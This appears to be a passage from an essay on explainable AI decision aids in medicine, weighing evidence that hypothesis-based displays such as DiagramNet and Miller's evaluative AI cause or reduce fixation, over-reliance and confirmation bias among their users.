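DiagramNet scores hypotheses about heart murmurs by how closely a recording matches the pattern each one predicts. A murmur is an extra sound that turbulent blood makes between the normal beats. Doctors distinguish murmurs partly by how their loudness changes over time. In aortic stenosis, a narrowed valve obstructs blood leaving the heart, and the murmur typically grows louder and then softer as the heart contracts. In mitral regurgitation, a leaking valve lets blood flow backwards, and the murmur typically stays about equally loud throughout the contraction.

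The program's design follows the steps of abduction that Peirce described. IPI Singapore, which offers the technology to companies for licensing, outlines how it works:

1. The program takes in the recording and makes an initial prediction.
2. It lists the possible diagnoses and retrieves the murmur shape that belongs to each.
3. It adjusts each shape to match the recording as closely as possible, then scores the match and checks whether the murmur occurs in the right phase of the heartbeat.
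4. It combines these results with its initial prediction to reach a final diagnosis.

To see how fitting works, suppose that the loudness of a murmur at five moments during a contraction is 1, 4, 6, 3 and 1. The best-fitting level line has a height of 3, the average of the readings. A common measure of mismatch is the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the readings, which is 4 + 1 + 9 + 0 + 4 = 18. A tent-shaped curve with values of 1, 3.5, 6, 3.5 and 1 has a mismatch of 0.5. The recording therefore fits aortic stenosis much better than mitral regurgitation.

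A close fit is weaker evidence if the shape is very flexible. A tent whose slopes can take any value includes the level line as a special case, so it will always fit at least as well, even when the patient has mitral regurgitation. A designer has to limit each shape's flexibility or account for it when scoring. The phase of the heartbeat is a separate check, since a murmur with the right shape at the wrong time does not support the diagnosis.

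The curve helps a doctor because she can compare it with what she hears. The usual attribution methods explain a prediction with a separate calculation after the model has made it, whereas in DiagramNet the fitted shapes contribute to the prediction. The program also uses its initial prediction, so in principle it could choose a diagnosis whose shape fits slightly worse than another's.

Comparing shapes with a recording can also show that every shape fits badly, which may happen if the patient has a condition that is not on the list. The weight of evidence discards this clue. A doctor who sees all the curves drawn over the recording could notice the poor fit and consider another condition. If she sees only the best-fitting curve, she may still notice that it fits poorly, but she has less chance to compare it with the others.

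Lim and colleagues report that DiagramNet made better predictions than the models they compared it with, and that medical students preferred its murmur diagrams to saliency maps. Their 2023 draft describes a user study with seven students and 40 cases. The students diagnosed from the heart sound before seeing the AI's output, and every AI diagnosis they saw was correct.

The study is useful evidence about which explanations medical students find clear, but it could not detect fixation on a wrong hypothesis from the AI. To detect that, researchers would have to include some wrong AI diagnoses and see whether a neatly drawn curve persuaded students to accept them. A student who switched from her own wrong answer to the AI's correct one might have understood the diagram or simply trusted the AI. The study also could not show whether listening first helped, because no students saw the AI's output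 first.

One of the researchers' aims was to increase expert users' trust. Greater trust is desirable when experts reject good advice, but it could worsen over-reliance when the program is wrong.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller's framework starts from a comparison of two imaginary friends who help you make decisions. Bluster always announces what he thinks is the right decision and then justifies it, which Miller argues is how most AI decision aids behave. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

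In evaluative AI, the aid can help the user rule out unlikely options or think of new ones, without having to recommend any. She then chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the aid shows the evidence for and against it. She can also ask for evidence that favours one hypothesis over another. This would compare pneumonia and embolism directly, which separate weights do not.

Miller thinks that fixation often lies behind both over-reliance and its opposite, the rejection of correct advice. His argument that evaluative AI reduces it runs roughly as follows:

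1. A single recommendation encourages people to fixate on the recommended option.
2. The usual explanations make this worse, because they give reasons for the recommendation and against its rivals. A user who disagrees learns nothing about the strengths of her own idea.
3. Good decision makers use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then look for evidence both for and against each of them.
4. An aid that supplies this evidence, and recommends nothing, supports the way they already work and gives them no single answer to fixate on.

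The first step in Miller's argument, that recommendations probably cause over-reliance by making people fixate, is the least secure. People may follow a recommendation for other reasons, such as automation bias or a sensible belief that the aid is usually right. Removing the recommendation would stop them from following it whatever their reason, so a fall in over-reliance would not show that fixation had caused the over-reliance.

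For the third step, Miller draws on work by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues on how experts make sense of a situation. He also cites a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The most successful trainees jumped to an early conclusion and then tested it by looking for evidence against it.

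This result supports Miller's decision to show contrary evidence. It gives weaker support to withholding a recommendation, since having an early favourite did not harm trainees who tested it. An aid that recommended pneumonia and then prominently displayed the strongest evidence against it might encourage the same behaviour. Miller's objection would apply to an aid that gave only the evidence in favour.

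He also considers aids that delay their recommendation so that users think about the problem first. He sees this as an improvement, but not enough, because the explanation still covers only the machine's preferred answer. He compares this to Bluster merely pausing before giving his opinion. Evaluative AI and examining the case first are therefore separate remedies, and a designer could use either alone.

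### How much the user really chooses

A user who can choose which hypotheses to examine may still look at only one. Suppose the X-ray in the invented case is not ready, and the doctor suspects pneumonia. She opens the page for pneumonia and sees that the pain supports it. The page shows no evidence against pneumonia because nobody has collected any yet. The aid's design lets her stop there, having confirmed what she already believed.

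Highlighting several likely hypotheses should help with this. Miller suggests that an aid could highlight every option whose probability is close enough to the highest one, and perhaps hide the probabilities. When only the pain is known, pneumonia is at 68% and embolism at 25%, a gap of about 44 percentage points. An aid that highlighted everything within 50 points of the leading option would draw the doctor's attention to both. With a limit of 40 points, it would highlight only pneumonia, which amounts to a recommendation.

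Hiding the probabilities also has a drawback. After both findings, embolism is almost three times as probable as pneumonia, and the doctor might want to know that before deciding which to treat first. She may be able to work it out anyway. In Le and colleagues' housing tool, the classes have equal priors, so a user can add up the weights for each class to identify the one the model would have recommended.

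Miller also acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, although he hopes that greater control will keep them engaged. Examining several hypotheses also takes more effort than reading one answer, so he recommends the approach for high-stakes, infrequent decisions that leave enough time to explore the options. A specialist reviewing a difficult lesion fits this description better than a doctor treating a patient who has collapsed.

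### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs on the features most likely to affect fixation. The designs can overlap. For example, the skin-lesion tool is an evaluative AI that uses the weight of evidence to score its hypotheses.

| Design | Who picks the hypotheses | Does the user see contrary evidence? | Is the list closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence, as Le and colleagues use it | The designers fix the list, and the user selects from it | Yes, as negative weights | Yes |
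| DiagramNet | The program tests the diagnoses for which it has shapes and chooses one | Only if the display includes poorly fitting shapes | Yes |
| Evaluative AI, as Miller describes it | The user, possibly with help from the aid | Yes, for any hypothesis she examines | Not necessarily, but his skin-lesion prototype has seven fixed diagnoses |

An open list is hard to build. If a doctor types in a diagnosis the designers left out, the aid needs the probability of each finding under that diagnosis before it can offer any evidence. A model trained on seven skin conditions has no such figures for an eighth. Adding "other" to the list reminds the doctor that more possibilities exist, but "other" covers many diseases, and the designers have to guess how often each finding occurs among them.

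## Whether listing hypotheses makes users overlook others

The list of only pneumonia and heart failure put the probability of pneumonia at 92% instead of 24%, so a doctor who trusted it would probably miss the embolism. According to the listing thesis, the list causes such mistakes, but she might have missed the embolism even without any aid.

The case for the thesis rests on four premises:

1. The correct answer may be missing from the list.
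2. Listing some candidates draws attention to them and away from the rest.
3. Users take evidence for a listed candidate as evidence against everything else, including candidates that are not on the list.
4. Users do not add candidates of their own.

A doctor who never adds a candidate to the list will miss every diagnosis it omits, whatever her reason for not adding any. Premises 2 and 3 are needed to explain why the list would cause her to miss them.

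### When the correct answer is missing

The first premise concerns the tool and its users' cases, so establishing it requires no psychology. It holds for the skin-lesion tool, which has seven fixed diagnoses. In some fields, researchers include the assumption of a complete list in their definition of the task. *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) is about programs that infer where someone is going from their movements so far. Its definition of the task starts with a given set of possible goals and includes the assumption that the true one is among them.

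Their example is a car that could be heading for a supermarket, a petrol station or a park. A right turn makes the park less likely because it would be a detour. When the car passes the turning for the petrol station, the supermarket becomes the most likely destination. If the driver is actually going to a bank just beyond the supermarket, every move she makes still looks like evidence for the supermarket, and nothing on the display would suggest otherwise.

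Because the short list is closed, it gives each condition its full probability divided by the share of patients who have any listed condition. In the invented case, pneumonia and heart failure together account for 26% of patients after both findings, so the short list raises the probability of pneumonia from 24% to about 92% (0.24 ÷ 0.26). The table follows the same patient from arrival.

| What the doctor knows | Pneumonia, all conditions included | Pneumonia, two-condition list | Patients who have either listed condition |
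|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the patient is breathless | 50% | 63% | 80% |
| Sharp pain as well | 68% | 94% | 73% |
| Sharp pain and a clear X-ray | 24% | 92% | 26% |

The two-condition list covers 80% of breathless patients, which its designers might consider acceptable, but only about a quarter of those with sharp pain and a clear X-ray. Overall coverage is therefore a poor guide to how often the list will fail patients whose findings are unusual for the conditions on it.

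A doctor could correct the display if she knew the figure in the last column, since 92% of 26% is 24%. The aid cannot supply that figure, so she would have to estimate how much the list leaves out.

### How well people allow for what a list omits

Psychologists have tested this kind of estimate with fault trees, diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that fails to start. Its seven main branches included a weak battery, a defective fuel system and vandalism, and the last branch was "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Some saw the whole tree, while others saw it with three branches removed.

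Mechanics with the shorter tree should have put the missing cases under "all other problems". Judging by the answers of those who saw the whole tree, that branch should have received about 44 of the 100 cars. It received about 22, so the mechanics had allowed for only about half of what was missing.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations for this error: people may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or the experiment's cover story may affect how they treat the tree. They found that the error arose mainly because the missing causes did not come to mind easily enough, though uncertainty about the branches contributed. According to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a shortened tree but still did not fully adjust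 for it.

How designers divide up the conditions also matters. *Fault Trees* reports that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it in two. An aid that listed bacterial and viral pneumonia separately might therefore make pneumonia as a whole seem more likely, even though the patient's findings were the same.

Doctors make similar errors. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman who had had pain in the lower right of her abdomen for 12 hours. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told everyone that the patient had exactly one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%. The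 table's figures for ectopic pregnancy are 100% minus the others.

| Diagnosis | Average probability, short list | Average probability, long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

"Everything else" covers the same diseases in both columns, so the two figures should have matched. Naming three of those diseases raised the category's total probability by 19 points and roughly halved the probability of gastroenteritis. Redelmeier and his colleagues call this unpacking. They suggest that the longer list either reminded doctors of diseases they had forgotten or made ones they had already considered more prominent.

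Unpacking can change what doctors do as well as what they believe. The same researchers described a woman with fever and a headache to 148 medical students. She had lupus, an autoimmune disease, and took steroids, which weaken the body's defences. Every student read that many diagnoses were possible, but half saw only sinusitis as an example, while the other half also saw four more serious possibilities, including an infection inside the skull. In the first group, 20% recommended a CAT scan of the head, compared with 32% in the second.

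These results support the second premise, but in a weaker form than critics of hypothesis-based explanations usually assume. Doctors with the short list still gave half of the probability to diseases not on it, so they had hardly fixated on the two listed. They also worked from a fixed paragraph, so the results do not show whether the list would have changed which questions they asked the patient.

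A more serious limitation is that the experiments compared short lists with longer ones but included no group without a list. A doctor who had to think of every diagnosis herself might have forgotten appendicitis just as easily. The results show that longer lists are better at reminding doctors of other diseases, which is a reason to lengthen them, but they do not show that a short list is worse than none.

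It can be reasonable to give more weight to a disease because someone has mentioned it. If an AI aid selects three diseases out of hundreds, a doctor can reasonably infer that it found something to support them. Redelmeier and colleagues considered a similar explanation of their results but thought it insufficient, partly because the same effect occurs when people know that the experimenter chose the possibility at random. With a real aid, the doctor's inference would be sound only to the extent that the program had assessed the diseases it left out. The skin-lesion tool assesses only seven diagnoses, so its omission of any other diagnosis is not evidence against it.

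### Evidence against everything else

On the two-condition display, sharp pain is strong evidence for pneumonia because it is ten times as common with pneumonia as with heart failure. If the doctor forgets that heart failure is the only comparison, she may make the mistake described in the third premise and think that the pain also makes an embolism less likely. The pain actually raises the probability of an embolism from 15% to 25%.

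The display makes the mistake easy because "evidence for pneumonia" sounds like a statement about pneumonia alone. The students who looked only at Coral Island's pots made a similar error, but they could have checked Shell Island's. Users can't make that check for an unlisted diagnosis because the display gives no figure for it.

Another of Redelmeier's experiments shows that people can overestimate the probability of one possibility when the alternatives are left unspecified. The researchers described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the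 averages add up to 164%.

The physicians did not simply exaggerate the probability of whatever they were asked about. When the researchers asked 149 medical students about the same man, half judged the probability that he would survive his hospital stay and half the probability that he would die during it. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People misjudged the probabilities when "everything else" included several possibilities that nobody had listed. A doctor who opens a page of evidence for and against pneumonia is in much the same position as these physicians.

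This makes the third premise plausible, but the physicians judged outcomes without seeing any scored evidence. Researchers could easily test the premise directly by giving two groups of doctors the same findings, showing one group a display that scores the pain as evidence for pneumonia, and asking both how likely an embolism is. If the doctors who saw the display gave lower estimates, they would be treating support for pneumonia as evidence against embolism, which the display never assessed.

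### Experiments with hypothesis-driven aids

Three experiments have compared the kind of aid Miller proposes with more conventional ones. All three measured people's accuracy, and two also measured how people relied on the AI. None measured whether people overlooked an answer that was not on the list, so they provide only indirect evidence about the fourth premise.

Le and colleagues tested their house-price tool on 302 people recruited online. Each person judged whether 12 houses had low, medium or high prices, and the model was wrong about six of them. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence behind it. Another group saw the same evidence without the recommendation. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three price classes, also without a recommendation.

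The researchers scored each person's stated probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct AI answer.

| What people saw | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence without the recommendation | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
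| Evidence about all three classes | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

Le and colleagues' formula for over-reliance counts any wrong answer to a question that the model also got wrong, even if the person chose a different wrong class. By that formula, people who saw evidence about all three classes correctly answered about 61% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 54% for people who saw a recommendation, and they took no longer.

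The middle row of the table helps to explain the improvement. Over-reliance fell by 20 points when the researchers hid the recommendation, and hardly changed when they added evidence about the other classes. The added evidence did help people use the model when it was right, cutting under-reliance from 41% to 24%. This pattern fits poorly with the view that people over-rely on an AI because they have not seen the case for the alternatives. It also fits poorly with the listing thesis, since seeing all the hypotheses did people no apparent harm. The comparison is imperfect because people in the middle group did not know which price class their evidence referred to, and many seem to have ignored it.

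In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their answers in writing. Those who saw all three classes often compared them. One participant compared low with medium, noticed that the house's age counted heavily against low, and chose medium. People in this group also mentioned the model's evidence more often than the other groups did, and relied less on their own knowledge of houses. That was harmless because there were only three possible answers, all of which they saw. But a doctor needs her own knowledge to think of a diagnosis that isn't listed, so the same shift could make her less likely to think of one.

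For one house, all the evidence about the medium price class was positive, and there was strong evidence against the high class. Every participant chose medium, but the price was high. The high class was on the list and participants could see the evidence about it, so the evidence itself was at fault, and a longer list would not have helped.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports less encouraging results. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, given 20 facts about each, such as their age and whether they had a degree. One group had no AI help. The others saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against, or both. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, people saw no recommendation and could open the evidence on each side by pressing a button.

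That last group had the worst average Brier score, at 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people with no AI and 0.17 for those who saw only a recommendation. Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the design made people less accurate, and it gives no sign that the design helped them.

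People's descriptions of how they decided offer weak evidence that they considered fewer facts. Without an AI, 92% mentioned at least one of the 20 facts, and the average was 3.1. Among those who could open the evidence, 55% mentioned a fact and the average was 1.6. But the figures were also lower for people who saw only a recommendation, at 66% and 2.0, so a list of evidence cannot be the whole cause. People with an AI may also have considered the facts but described the AI instead. Kornowicz suggests that they were leaving some of the thinking to the AI.

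The task could not show whether people overlook unlisted answers, because every income is either above the median or not. With only two possibilities, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so the reasoning described as a mistake in the third premise is correct.

Alshehri and colleagues used a harder task. Their 275 participants looked at maps of a ship's movements, estimated which of three ports it was heading for, and decided whether to send the coast guard. The AI was right half the time. One group saw the AI's probabilities with an explanation, a second saw only its top answer with an explanation, and a third saw the strongest evidence for and against each possibility.

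For the ship's destination, the third group made better estimates than the second in three of the four complex scenarios, but worse estimates in the fourth and in both simple scenarios. They did better than the group with probabilities in only one of the six scenarios. They over-relied on the AI less than either of the other groups and under-relied on it more. The results for the coast guard were mixed.

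People with the evidence display also finished faster than those who saw probabilities, who took about 15% longer. Alshehri and colleagues suspect that the faster group did not evaluate every option and instead used the evidence to check what they already thought. That would be the selective form of confirmation bias, and the best sign so far that a hypothesis-based explanation can encourage it. But the researchers did not record what people looked at, and a display without probabilities also contains less to read, which could explain the difference on its own.

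All three experiments gave people a complete set of answers. A house has to fall into one of the three price classes, an income has to be on one side of the median, and the ship was always heading for one of the three ports. Users therefore had no reason or opportunity to add another answer. To test the fourth premise, researchers would need cases in which the correct answer is missing from the list, a space for users to write in their own answers, and a comparison group that sees no list. They could then count how many people in each group thought of the correct answer.

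### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence work offers some evidence on whether lists can widen people's thinking. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on one explanation too soon. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and judges the hypothesis with the least evidence against it to be the most likely. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer calls this a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

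The experiment on the explosion aboard the USS Iowa partly tested this claim. Cheikes and colleagues taught the technique to 12 of their 24 participants, who filled in the table as they read the evidence. The other 12 read the same evidence but scored it only at the end. The technique made no significant difference to how firmly participants held to the cause they had first favoured.

The technique's effect on how people weighed the evidence depended on their experience. Among participants who had never worked as analysts, the correlation between confidence in a cause and later scores for evidence about it was 0.77 without the technique and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, the technique had no detectable effect. The inexperienced group had only 12 people, seven of whom used the technique, so the large difference needs confirmation. The technique also changed how people misread neutral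 items. Of the neutral items that people misread, they took 61 of 78 as support for a cause without the technique and 53 of 101 with it, which is close to an even split.

Later studies have mostly failed to find a benefit. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reviews two of them. In a trial with 50 intelligence analysts, those trained in the technique were no more accurate than the untrained analysts, and their probabilities were less consistent with each other. However, 80% of the untrained analysts drew up a similar table on their own, which weakened the comparison. In another trial, 191 law students chose what further evidence to collect about a suspect. Both the students who had learned the technique and those who had only read about cognitive bias mostly chose questions that could show the suspect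 was innocent.

Dhami and colleagues also ran two studies. In the first, 161 staff and students at a British university saw the same information in different layouts. People who saw it in Heuer's layout were no less biased than people who read it as ordinary text, but people who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less biased. The researchers think this arrangement makes it easier to take in one hypothesis at a time. In the second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts who took part showed no confirmation bias in the first place.

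Together, the studies suggest that listing rival hypotheses in a table rarely makes people more biased and does not reliably make them less so. They provide little evidence about whether people overlook unlisted hypotheses. Heuer's first step, in which people with different points of view suggest as many hypotheses as they can, is the most likely to widen an analyst's thinking. The Iowa experiment omitted this step and gave everyone three causes, and Dhami and colleagues supplied two hypotheses for each problem.

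Without that step, the technique cannot make up for an incomplete list. In the invented case, the clear X-ray counts against pneumonia, and both findings count against heart failure. A doctor who compared only these two diagnoses would find less evidence against pneumonia and choose it. Neither finding counts against an embolism, but she would discover this only if she had listed it.

### Lists from language models

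A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can name any disease described in its training text. Its list is therefore more likely to include something the doctor has not considered than the list of a program with only seven categories.

McDuff and colleagues tested this in a trial that *Nature* published in 2025. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases from published reports. For each case, the clinician first wrote a differential diagnosis unaided, then revised it using either search engines and standard reference works, or those sources plus a language model. The correct diagnosis was among the first ten entries of the revised list in 52% of cases with the language model and 44% without it. Clinicians who used the model also wrote more comprehensive lists.

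This is the most direct evidence against the claim that listing hypotheses generally makes users overlook others. If a diagnosis appears on a doctor's list only after she has consulted the program, she would otherwise have overlooked it. Her list is also a closer measure of what critics worry about than over-reliance or a Brier score, because it records which possibilities she has in mind.

The trial does not show whether other aids would have the same effect. The clinicians had already written their own lists, which may have made the program less likely to influence their ideas. The cases were unusual enough for a journal to publish, and a reminder of rare diseases probably helps more in such cases than with an ordinary breathless patient. An average improvement could also include some cases in which the program's suggestions led a doctor to drop a correct diagnosis.

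Doctors do not necessarily benefit from access to a good list. Kornowicz cites a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues in which an AI working alone did up to 15.5 percentage points better than the control group, yet people who had its help did not reliably improve. If users in such a study keep their own ideas and ignore better ones from the program, they are making the opposite error to the one the listing thesis predicts, in which users fixate on the listed hypotheses and overlook others.

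### If the user chooses the hypotheses

Miller could accept much of the argument about lists but deny that it applies to evaluative AI, where the user decides which hypotheses to examine. However, she may still examine only the one she favours. Kornowicz recorded how often people in his experiment pressed the buttons to open evidence, and his figures give some support to both sides. Of the 91 people who could choose, 57 opened evidence in every round, while the other 34 skipped it in at least some rounds, even though accuracy earned them a bonus. People who opened the evidence for one side usually opened the other within a few seconds, so they were not avoiding unwelcome evidence.

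In that experiment, looking at both sides took two clicks and covered every possible answer. With seven diagnoses, a doctor could read the evidence for and against pneumonia, feel that she had been fair, and never open the other six pages. The results from physicians who judged the outcomes of a heart attack suggest that she would probably rate pneumonia too highly, because she would be comparing it with unspecified alternatives. Miller's proposal removes the machine's influence over which diagnosis she considers first, but it does not prevent this error. In one respect it makes matters worse, since a list of the other diagnoses would at least have reminded her of them.

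His suggestion that the aid highlight several likely options would help here. So would the advice of Redelmeier and colleagues, who recommend that doctors break up the unspecified alternative and compare equally specific possibilities. An aid could do this automatically when the doctor opened the page for pneumonia, by listing the conditions that make up "not pneumonia" and showing how well each fits the same findings. She could then compare pneumonia directly with an embolism, if the designers had included that condition.

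## Whether ordinary classifiers cause the same bias

A list of hypotheses may narrow a doctor's thinking, but supporters of hypothesis-based explanations can argue that going back to a program that outputs a single label would narrow it even further.

### A label as a list of one

"Pulmonary embolism, 69%" is in effect a list of one hypothesis, and a feature attribution adds evidence about that hypothesis alone. The parity argument builds on this:

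1. If naming some diagnoses draws attention away from the rest, naming one leaves more diagnoses unnamed than naming three.
2. If users take evidence for a named diagnosis as evidence against the others, a feature attribution invites the same mistake, with no rival on the screen to correct it.
3. An ordinary classifier should therefore cause at least as much fixation as a hypothesis-based explanation.

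In the invented case, 31 of every 100 patients with sharp pain and a clear X-ray have something other than an embolism. A display that names only embolism omits the correct diagnosis for all 31, and adding pneumonia reduces that number to 7. Like a doctor given only a label, the physicians who overestimated whichever heart attack outcome they were asked about had no explicit list of alternatives.

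The argument works against critics who reject lists but accept labels. It doesn't show that either format causes fixation, because its first two steps are conditional.

It also assumes that the number of named hypotheses is what matters, but the formats differ in other ways. A label with a probability of 69% leaves a 31% chance of something else. The probabilities in the closed list of pneumonia and heart failure added up to 100%, which left no room for other diagnoses. A doctor might reasonably read a label as the program's best guess and a list as the full range of possibilities, in which case the list would do more to stop her thinking of other diagnoses.

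### Why a worked-out hypothesis might persuade more

Another reply to the parity argument is that a hypothesis is more persuasive when it comes with a plausible story in the user's own professional terms. Suppose the aid explains that a clot has irritated the lining of the lung, which causes sharp pain but often leaves the X-ray clear. A doctor could repeat this to a colleague, and may stop looking for other diagnoses because the story seems complete. A bare label or a heat map gives the doctor much less of an explanation to accept.

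*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea with 283 people online. Participants looked at data on 15 university students, such as their grades and debts, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's prediction, which was right for 11 of the 15 students, and made a final choice. One group saw no explanation. The others saw which data had influenced the AI's prediction, shown as coloured highlights in the table, a bar chart or written text. All three explanations were feature attributions for a single label.

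When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, the format of the explanation made a large difference to whether they switched to the AI's answer. Compared with no explanation, the text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and the bar chart by 4.9, while the highlights had no clear effect. These estimates are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2 to 22 for the text and 1.2 to 21 for the chart. They also apply to people with no experience of AI; among people with some experience, the text multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

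The text was persuasive whether or not the AI was right. Inexperienced people who read it switched in 77% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right.

However, the researchers tested the text and the chart in a second round, with a different AI. In the first round, they had chosen the AI's answers in advance and worked backwards from them to the explanations. Some of the difference could therefore come from the AI or the content of its explanations rather than their format.

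Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, also found signs that explanations people like can mislead them. Their 136 participants answered questions about short texts with help from an AI that was right half the time. The explanations included computed saliency maps, highlights made by people, and text written by ChatGPT. Participants who trusted the AI and liked its explanations more tended to answer fewer questions correctly. One kind of saliency map was rated lowest for helpfulness and trust, yet the people who used it scored highest.

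The groups' scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Pafla and colleagues also acknowledge that distrust was bound to help people whose AI was wrong half the time. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive explanations would affect people who use a more accurate AI.

These experiments make it plausible that a well-told story increases over-reliance, but designers can add a story to either format. Spillner's most persuasive explanation was an ordinary classifier's feature attribution written out in sentences. A hypothesis-based explanation can instead consist of numerical weights, and if it includes the evidence against a diagnosis, any story in it should be less persuasive. The danger raised in the reply therefore comes from how explanations are written, which only partly overlaps with whether they are hypothesis-based or come from a classifier.

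### When the AI agrees with the user

An ordinary classifier can feed confirmation bias when its output matches what the user already thinks. Health Education England, formerly the training body for England's health service, lists two such biases among clinicians who use AI: accepting its output uncritically when it matches their intuition, and dismissing it without proper consideration when it does not. Both can occur even when the AI gives no explanation, since a label alone can match or contradict a doctor's intuition.

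In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (2024), Bashkirova and Krpan gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases and recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their initial diagnoses. Those who claimed greater expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgement.

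Trusting an AI more when it agrees with you is not necessarily a bias. Suppose that a doctor is right in 70% of cases and an AI in 80%, that there are only two possible diagnoses, and that their errors are independent. They will both be right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%. When they agree, the chance that the AI is right is:

0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.06) = 90%

The AI alone is right in 24% of cases and the doctor alone in 14%. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is therefore:

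0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) = 63%

A perfectly rational doctor would trust this AI more when it agreed with her. When they disagreed, she would adopt its answer unless she had a special reason to be confident about the case. She would show bias if she routinely kept her own answer without such a reason, or if agreement made her more confident than it should. Agreement can easily make her overconfident when she and the AI find the same cases difficult. If they were both wrong on the same 15% of cases instead of 6%, with each one's overall accuracy unchanged, the answers they agreed on would be right only 81% of the time.

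Bashkirova and Krpan's results therefore fit confirmation bias, but they also fit people sensibly using their own judgement to check the AI. The same is true of a study by Rosenbacke that Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) describe in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. Doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections, and when the AI agreed with a wrong diagnosis, almost none of them changed it. Such cases made up two-thirds of all errors. This "false confirmation" is harmful, but an unbiased doctor would also have had little reason to change her mind.

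### Pathologists' estimates

Rosbach and colleagues tried to separate confirmation bias from a simpler tendency to stick with one's first answer. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again. This time they also saw an AI's estimate, coloured dots on the cells it had detected, and one example each of a tumour cell and a normal cell. The AI was a real model, accurate on about half the images.

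The first analysis covered cases where the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was off by more than five points. For each extra point between the expert's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's.

This pattern does not require confirmation bias. Suppose an expert always moves a fixed fraction k of the way from her own estimate to the AI's:

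final estimate = own estimate + k × (AI's estimate − own estimate)

The remaining distance to the AI's estimate is then:

AI's estimate − final estimate = (1 − k) × (AI's estimate − own estimate)

If k is 0.39, the remaining distance grows by 0.61 points for every point of disagreement, even though the expert treats all advice alike. That would be anchoring on her own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second analysis to test whether the AI's influence depended on how close its estimate was to the expert's.

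| AI's estimate | Weight of the expert's first estimate | Weight of the AI's estimate | Average share of the distance moved | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of the expert's | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 3.87 |
| More than 15 points away | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 3.24 |

The first two columns of figures come from a statistical model of the final estimates. The next column is an index of reliance on advice, calculated by dividing how far the expert's estimate moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining between the final estimate and the AI's. An expert who started at 40%, saw an AI estimate of 50% and ended at 46% would score 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.6.

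Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts showed confirmation bias. Their comparison is the right kind of test because anchoring with a fixed k, or accepting whatever the machine outputs, would give the same weights in both rows. But the difference could have several other causes.

One is how the researchers chose the cases. The top row includes only cases in which the expert, the AI and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, while the bottom row has no such restriction. Another is that the two estimates in the top row are always close, so they rise and fall together from image to image, which makes their separate influences hard to estimate with the model. The index of reliance avoids that difficulty, and it differs much less between the rows. It can also be reasonable to give less weight to an estimate far from one's own, since such an estimate is more likely to come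 from a faulty reading of the image.

The experiment also had no group that estimated the images twice without the AI. Experts may not have remembered their estimates from two weeks earlier, so some of the apparent movement may be ordinary inconsistency.

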